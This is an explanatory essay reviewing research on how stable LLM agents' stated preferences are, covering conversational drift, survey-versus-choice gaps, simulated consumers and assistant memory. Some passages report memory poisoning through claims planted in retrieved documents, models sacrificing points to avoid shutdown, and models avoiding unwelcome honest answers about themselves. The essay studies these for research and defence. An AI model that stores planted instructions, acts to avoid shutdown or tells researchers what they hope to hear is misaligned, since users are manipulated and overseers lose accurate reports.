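With reminders, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. Reminders worked better in a second task, in which models played airline and retail customers. There, restating the customer's goal reduced the average distance by 6 to 12 per cent for all three models.

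The general finding that drift didn't keep growing is plausible, at least over conversations this short. Siahkamari and colleagues found something similar for stated views: 80 per cent of the agents with no assigned view gave the same rating in each of the last three rounds. If the same holds in the handbag market, the schoolteacher's interest in handbags would stop growing after some number of dates.

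But an agent's preference could change while its distance from GPT-4.1, the reference model, stays constant. For example, the agent could go from wanting handbags to wanting watches. Levelling off is also different from fading. In the invented example, the distance stays near 10 for as long as the conversation continues, so a preference that followed the same pattern would last just as long.

Whether a change lasts after the conversation depends on what remains in the prompt. An assistant that starts a new chat with no memory returns to its original probabilities, while an agent with stored memories could keep some of the change. Geng and colleagues asked their second question immediately after each activity and left how long the changes last to future work. They could extend the test by having GPT-5 spend an hour on unrelated coding after a debate, then asking it about the street artists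 again. They could ask once with the debate still in its prompt and once with only the model's own summary of it.

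## What follows for treating stated preferences as stable

Relying on an agent's stated preference assumes that the statement predicts what the agent would choose now, and that the preference will still hold after the agent has talked to others, read something or stored more memories. These assumptions can fail separately. An agent might say it prefers to save and then buy a handbag a minute later, with no conversation in between. Or it might save all week, then spend the money after a friend shows off a watch. The experiments with dates and debates mostly test the second assumption, but if the first is false, even a stable answer is little help in predicting what the agent will choose.

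### Whether an answer predicts a choice

In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents' survey answers predict how they behave in conversation. They gave each agent a short demographic persona and surveyed it alone on one of nine topics, such as taxes or whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi, to get a preference score from 1 to 5. They also asked it nine yes-or-no questions to measure how open it was to changing its mind. They then paired agents for a conversation, and another language model scored how much the two agreed at the end, also from 1 to 5.

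With Gemma-3-12B, the preferences agents stated in the survey only partly predicted how much they agreed. Agreement averaged 3.76 for pairs with identical preferences and 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale. But pairs that shared a strong liking averaged 4.8, while pairs that shared a strong dislike averaged only 2.6. Among pairs with opposite preferences, the agents least open to persuasion agreed the most. Across nine models, agents passed the two simplest tests in 12 of 18 cases and the four stricter ones in 2 of 36.

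Some of the stricter tests may be too strict. One requires that the topic make no detectable difference when two agents' preferences match, a requirement that gets harder to meet as the number of conversations grows. The judging model might also mistake a string of shared complaints for disagreement. Because the researchers surveyed agents only before they talked, we can't tell why some stubborn opponents ended up agreeing. The survey may have measured their preferences poorly, or the conversation may have changed their minds. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the pass rates may not apply to the best current models.

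Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared general principles with decisions in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, put each to a model in ten paraphrases, and paired it with several concrete scenarios. If p is the share of paraphrases in which the model endorses a principle, and q is the share of scenarios in which its choice follows that principle, the deviation is

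D = |q − p|

A model that endorses a principle nine times out of ten but follows it five times out of ten has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

Not all of these deviations are inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then steered an imaginary car into one person to save five, but refused to steer it into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation, although the model had never said it would sacrifice two. Another of their examples is closer to the dating experiment. GPT-4.1 said that people choosing a partner follow their own inclinations more than social norms. Then, playing a man choosing between two women, it picked a very attractive one over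 one with a higher income, but switched when the prompt added a list of other people's choices, most of which went the other way.

The gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends partly on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that stated values matched forced choices in concrete scenarios much better when models could give neutral answers to the general questions, presumably because this removed comparisons on which they had no firm view. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many kept answering "depends", and the match fell to around zero or below.

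In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, reported a more careful comparison, which uses one formula for both kinds of evidence. Leaving out a constant, an agent's utility is

U = θₘ · [(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ · |X − Y| + θₙ · E

Here X is the agent's own payoff, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights θₘ, θₑ and θₙ measure how much the agent cares about money, equality and the environment, and θₐ is the share of its concern for money that goes to the partner. Suppose one option gives the agent 12 tokens and its partner 4, and a second gives the agent 8 and its partner 14. If only money matters and θₐ is 0.5, the options are worth 8 and 11, so the agent should take the second. If θₐ is 0, they are worth 12 and 8, and it should take the first.

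Abels and colleagues estimated these weights for three open models, first from 15 preference tests and then from three games about shared resources and collective risks. Ten of the tests were already established, and the researchers designed the other five. They also estimated how much of each model's play came from short-sighted planning, repetition or random slips, so that they would not count mistakes as selfishness.

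In the tests, models without a persona gave the partner's payoff roughly as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave it almost no weight, and they gave the environment much less weight than in the tests. Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because the gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

Assigning personas steered agents' priorities, but only roughly. Across 23 personas with defined priorities, the correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.83 in the tests and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. Agents told to care only about the environment had average environmental weights of 0.88 and 0.99 in two games, but 0.42 in the third. Finer differences in instructions had little effect in the games, where personas with intended money weights of one third and one half averaged 0.47 and 0.48.

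Weights estimated in one game helped predict the models' choices in another, so the models weren't choosing at random. But the preference tests predicted choices in the games poorly. Most of those tests also consist of choices, so checking an agent's words against its choices requires choices that resemble the ones that matter. Even the games don't closely resemble real decisions, because the tokens buy nothing and the partners follow fixed rules stated in the prompt.

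People's stated preferences can also differ from their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyzes data from 1,396 people who said which qualities they valued in an AI model's responses and then rated actual responses. Their priorities matched their ratings when the analysis measured a quality by how other people perceived each model, but not when it used features of the text. So a gap between stated preferences and choices can come from how the qualities are measured as well as from the chooser.

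### Simulated consumers

Market researchers have the most obvious use for an agent's stated preferences. Companies now routinely give a model a consumer's persona and ask what it would buy, according to *RealCompanion* (2026).

There is a good case for treating stated preferences as stable. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated consumers with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys about personal care products. Models that had to rate their interest from 1 to 5 nearly always chose the middle. The researchers therefore let each simulated consumer reply in its own words, then converted the reply into a rating by measuring how close its meaning was to five reference statements. This raised the similarity between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ones from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means identical.

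The simulated panel also ranked the products well. Its correlation with the human panels was 90 per cent of the best one could expect, given how noisy human panels are. Maier and colleagues estimated that limit by splitting each human panel in half and measuring how well the halves agreed. If the halves had a correlation of 0.7, a simulated panel with a correlation of 0.63 would score 90 per cent. This is impressive for a method that needs no training on consumer data, although the team works for PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, which have an interest in its success.

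In one check, they removed the demographic details from the personas. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings then looked even more like the human ones, with a similarity of 0.91, but its score for ranking the products fell from 92 per cent to 50 per cent. A company that checked only whether the ratings looked realistic would have chosen the worse panel.

Each simulated consumer answered alone. That may be fine for a product like toothpaste, whose appeal probably depends little on who else uses it, but it is risky for a handbag. Suppose a share a of consumers would buy a product if nobody else had it, and each extra percentage point of ownership persuades another b points to buy. Ownership then settles at the level q where

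q = a + b · q, so q = a / (1 − b)

In an invented example, a kettle has a = 20 per cent and b = 0, so it ends at 20 per cent. A handbag has a = 12 per cent and b = 0.6, so it ends at 12 / 0.4 = 30 per cent. A panel surveyed once would rank the kettle first, and the company would drop the handbag, even though it would have been more successful. The gap between agents with and without dates in the spending experiment suggests that simulated shoppers can differ in a similar way.

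Human panels have the same limitation, because researchers usually question them only once, before a product has spread. But a simulated panel is much cheaper to question again. Researchers could tell a random half of the simulated consumers that none of their friends own the handbag, and tell the rest that half of their friends do. If 12 per cent of the first group and 42 per cent of the second would buy it, then b is (42 − 12) / (50 − 0) = 0.6.

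That figure would describe the model, though, and people may not be equally easy to influence. A company would have to check it against the sales of earlier products that spread by word of mouth. For panels in general, *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) similarly recommends using human evidence on the particular question to decide whether to trust, correct or abandon one.

### Assistants that remember and buy

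When an assistant shops for someone, the preferences that matter are the user's, and the assistant only keeps a record of them. That record can be wrong or out of date. Even an accurate record can cause trouble when the assistant applies it to something unrelated.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this spillover in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. In one example, an assistant remembers that its user likes to skim novels. When the user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it sets the validation mode to "quick" when it should have chosen "comprehensive". The researchers built 105 such scenarios, each pairing personal tastes with a professional task where those tastes should not matter.

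They compared agents that had these memories of personal tastes with agents that had equally long and detailed memories of everyday life with no such leaning. Most of the social experiments lack a neutral comparison of this kind. Across eight models, the neutral memories worsened between 5 and 12 per cent of the critical settings, while the memories of personal tastes worsened between 38 and 83 per cent. Shared vocabulary explains part of the effect. After they swapped memories between scenarios so that the words no longer matched, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85 per cent of the effect and GPT-5.4 kept 41 per cent.

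Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these rates do not estimate how often assistants go wrong in practice. They do show that an assistant can treat a stored taste as a general instruction. Bowles required a preference to persist across situations, but that persistence can be a fault in an assistant, as when a user's thrift about holidays leads it to choose the cheapest backup system for a hospital.

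The obvious defences help only partly. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50 to 33 per cent, still far above the neutral level of 7 per cent. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from the 105 scenarios, but it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant memories in harder cases, where a memory was relevant to the task only indirectly. For example, a memory that a user follows Peter Singer's ethics matters when they ask for a meal plan, which should probably be vegetarian.

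Out-of-date records are a harder problem, because an assistant must update its memory to be useful, but accepting every update makes it easy to manipulate. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that has recorded a user's liking for detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, it reads a statement that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, or may want brevity only in certain meetings. The statement could also be sarcastic, or someone may have hidden it in a document that the assistant retrieved.

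Many assistants rely on how recent a statement is or on where it came from. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only these two clues. Let A be the rate at which the rule accepts planted claims, and R the rate at which it rejects real changes of mind. Then, against the best imitator,

A + R ≥ 1 − δ

where δ measures how different real and planted claims still look on those two clues, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for completely distinct. If δ is 0.3, a rule that rejects only 20 per cent of real changes must accept at least 50 per cent of the planted ones.

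Their own system also uses the history of the user's preferences. It can keep the old record, add a new one, replace the old one, or limit it to a particular setting, such as meetings. If it is unsure, it can ask the user or quarantine the new claim, storing it where it can't affect replies until something confirms it. Different kinds of preference also fade at different speeds. Before a further adjustment that the system learns, a lasting value keeps about 87 per cent of its strength after two weeks without confirmation, a preference tied to one project keeps about 25 per cent, and a goal for a single session keeps almost none.

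The researchers tested it on simulated users.

| How the assistant updates its memory | Real changes it followed | Planted claims that succeeded | Jokes, typos and weak hints it wrongly stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Accepts only what arrives through the user | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Trained on the same examples, with a simpler memory | 82.1% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
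| Hossain and colleagues' system | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on labelled examples, since the simpler trained system did nearly as well. The security advantage also disappeared when attackers tailored their text to the system. Planted claims then succeeded 24.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.1 per cent under the rule that accepts only what arrives through the user, a difference that could be due to chance. But that rule let through 43.6 per cent of planted claims when users pasted in text that an attacker had written.

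For purchases, asking is probably the best of these options, because a question takes the user a few seconds to answer and a wrong guess may cost a few hundred dollars. Hossain and colleagues limited their system to about one question in every twelve interactions, which seems too few for an assistant that can spend the user's money.

Before acting on a stored preference, the assistant should also check who stated it, when, and what it was meant to cover. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists these details among the properties every stored record should have, along with a way to undo both the record and the decisions that followed from it. Its survey of 435 works found that researchers have paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving records than to governing them. Knowing where a record came from matters most if shopping assistants negotiate with sellers'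 agents, because after a long chat about a handbag, an assistant's memory will contain a lot of praise from the seller's agent that isn't evidence of what the user wants.

The user's past choices are a useful check on the record. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment on risky decisions in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better through choices than through descriptions, and two well-chosen decisions could be as informative as a written statement. But the choices have to be the user's own, because an assistant that wrongly believes its user likes cheap coffee will keep buying it, and its purchase history will then seem to confirm the mistake. Returns and cancelled orders would be better evidence of what the user likes.

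### Asking a model what it wants

Some developers and researchers ask models about their own preferences, partly because a model might put less effort into tasks it would rather avoid, and partly because its preferences might matter morally. The evidence that stated preferences can mislead also applies to these answers, and there is no user to consult.

One way to test a stated preference is to make the model act on it. Anthropic reported tests of this kind for Claude 4 in 2025 and for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos in 2026. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests covered only five features of a task, such as its difficulty and urgency. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had models play a game where earning the most points brought a penalty, such as being shut down. A model that cares about avoiding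 shutdown should give up some points to avoid it.

Wang and colleagues had 20 models from ten developers choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. They argue that this makes the choice more meaningful than one made in the imaginary scenarios of *Alignment Revisited*, where the answer has no consequences. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

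The researchers also looked for preferences that carried over from one setting to another. They let models write about anything they liked, then wrote questions that would prompt similar text. When models later had to choose between these questions and real ones from Quora, they nearly always chose the questions based on their own free writing. This is better evidence than a single answer, but writing quality is a simpler explanation for some of it. Models also preferred well-written questions, and a language model had helped write the new ones, while ordinary people wrote the Quora questions. Rewriting the Quora questions in the same polished style would show how much of the preference is about subject matter.

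More capable models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. This trend was clear for questions. For a second set of tasks, taken from paid occupations, it was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed.

Asking models about their preferences calls for caution because all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. If a model also softens unwelcome answers about itself, it may tell a worried researcher that it is content and a sympathetic one that it suffers. Researchers could test for this by asking the same question while varying the answer they seem to hope for.

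None of this shows whether a preference would survive a conversation, because the models made their choices without one. Suppose a model says it doesn't mind being shut down, spends an hour discussing memory and death with another copy of itself, and then says it does mind. The conversation may have given it a new preference, led it to express one it had been trained not to mention, or drawn it into a familiar story about machines that fear death. The change shows that the first answer doesn't hold in every context, but not that the second is more sincere or that the model wants nothing.

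An unchanged answer would not establish that a preference is stable, since a developer can train a model to give the same reply every time. Testing whether a new answer affects what the model does would be more informative. Suppose the model now gives up points to avoid shutdown and still does so after an hour of unrelated work. If an equally long conversation about arithmetic does not produce the same behavior, the original conversation has changed more than the model's wording. Whether the model experiences anything is a separate question, and Wang and colleagues take no position on it.

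### When an agent ought to change

Too much stability can also be a defect. People drop a favourite restaurant after a bad meal, come to like olives, and stop wanting a car when they move to a city with good trains. A simulated consumer whose preferences never changed like this would be a poor model of a person, and an assistant that ignored such changes would be annoying. The rule that accepts only what arrives through the user missed about a quarter of real changes. Gu and colleagues say that sensitivity to context can be an advantage when flexibility matters, though less so in a field like law.

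Whether an agent changes for relevant reasons is therefore a better measure of quality than how much it changes. If the thrifty schoolteacher learns that the handbag's strap breaks within a month, its bids should fall. If it spends an evening discussing a power cut, its bids should stay the same. An agent that changes its bids in both cases is too easily swayed, and one that changes them in neither is too rigid. The rigid agent will always score better on a test that includes only irrelevant conversations.

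Compliments about a handbag are harder to classify. Stigler and Becker would call them relevant, because they show that the bag brings distinction. A simulated shopper should respond to them as real shoppers do, even if that response is foolish. An assistant spending a user's money should ignore another agent's compliments unless the user cares about them. Researchers therefore need to decide what they want the agent to do before they measure its stability, because the same shift in bidding can be a success in a simulation and a failure in an assistant.

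### A practice for reporting preferences

An agent's published preference is much more useful when researchers describe how they obtained it. The description should include the model and its version, the persona, the contents of the agent's memory, the exact question and the order of the options. It should also cover whether the agent could give a neutral answer and whether its choice had consequences for it.

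The researcher should then ask the same question again in several conditions, giving the agent a matching choice each time. The numbers below are invented and describe ten runs of 50 agents in each condition, with each agent choosing either to have a $2,000 handbag or to keep the money.

| Condition | Say they prefer the bag | Buy the bag | Lowest and highest run, purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 10% | 8% | 4% to 12% |
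| Second fresh start | 12% | 9% | 4% to 14% |
| After an evening about a power cut | 15% | 10% | 6% to 16% |
| After an evening with people who own the bag | 20% | 34% | 12% to 56% |

The first two rows show how much the answers vary when nothing has happened. The third shows the effect of any long conversation, so it is the right baseline for the fourth. Against that baseline, meeting owners of the bag raised stated preference by 5 points (20 − 15) and purchases by 24 (34 − 10), so a researcher who only asked the agents what they wanted would have missed most of the effect.

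Another round after several days without contact would show whether the change lasts, and the other tests of a lasting taste could follow if the answer matters enough. These tests need not be expensive. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on model calls for all 20 models.

The last column may be the most useful, though it is the easiest to leave out. An average of 34 per cent could come from ten runs that all ended near that figure, or from five that ended near 12 per cent and five near 56. In the second case, the average describes none of the runs, and someone who relies on a single simulation or assistant will get only one of those outcomes.
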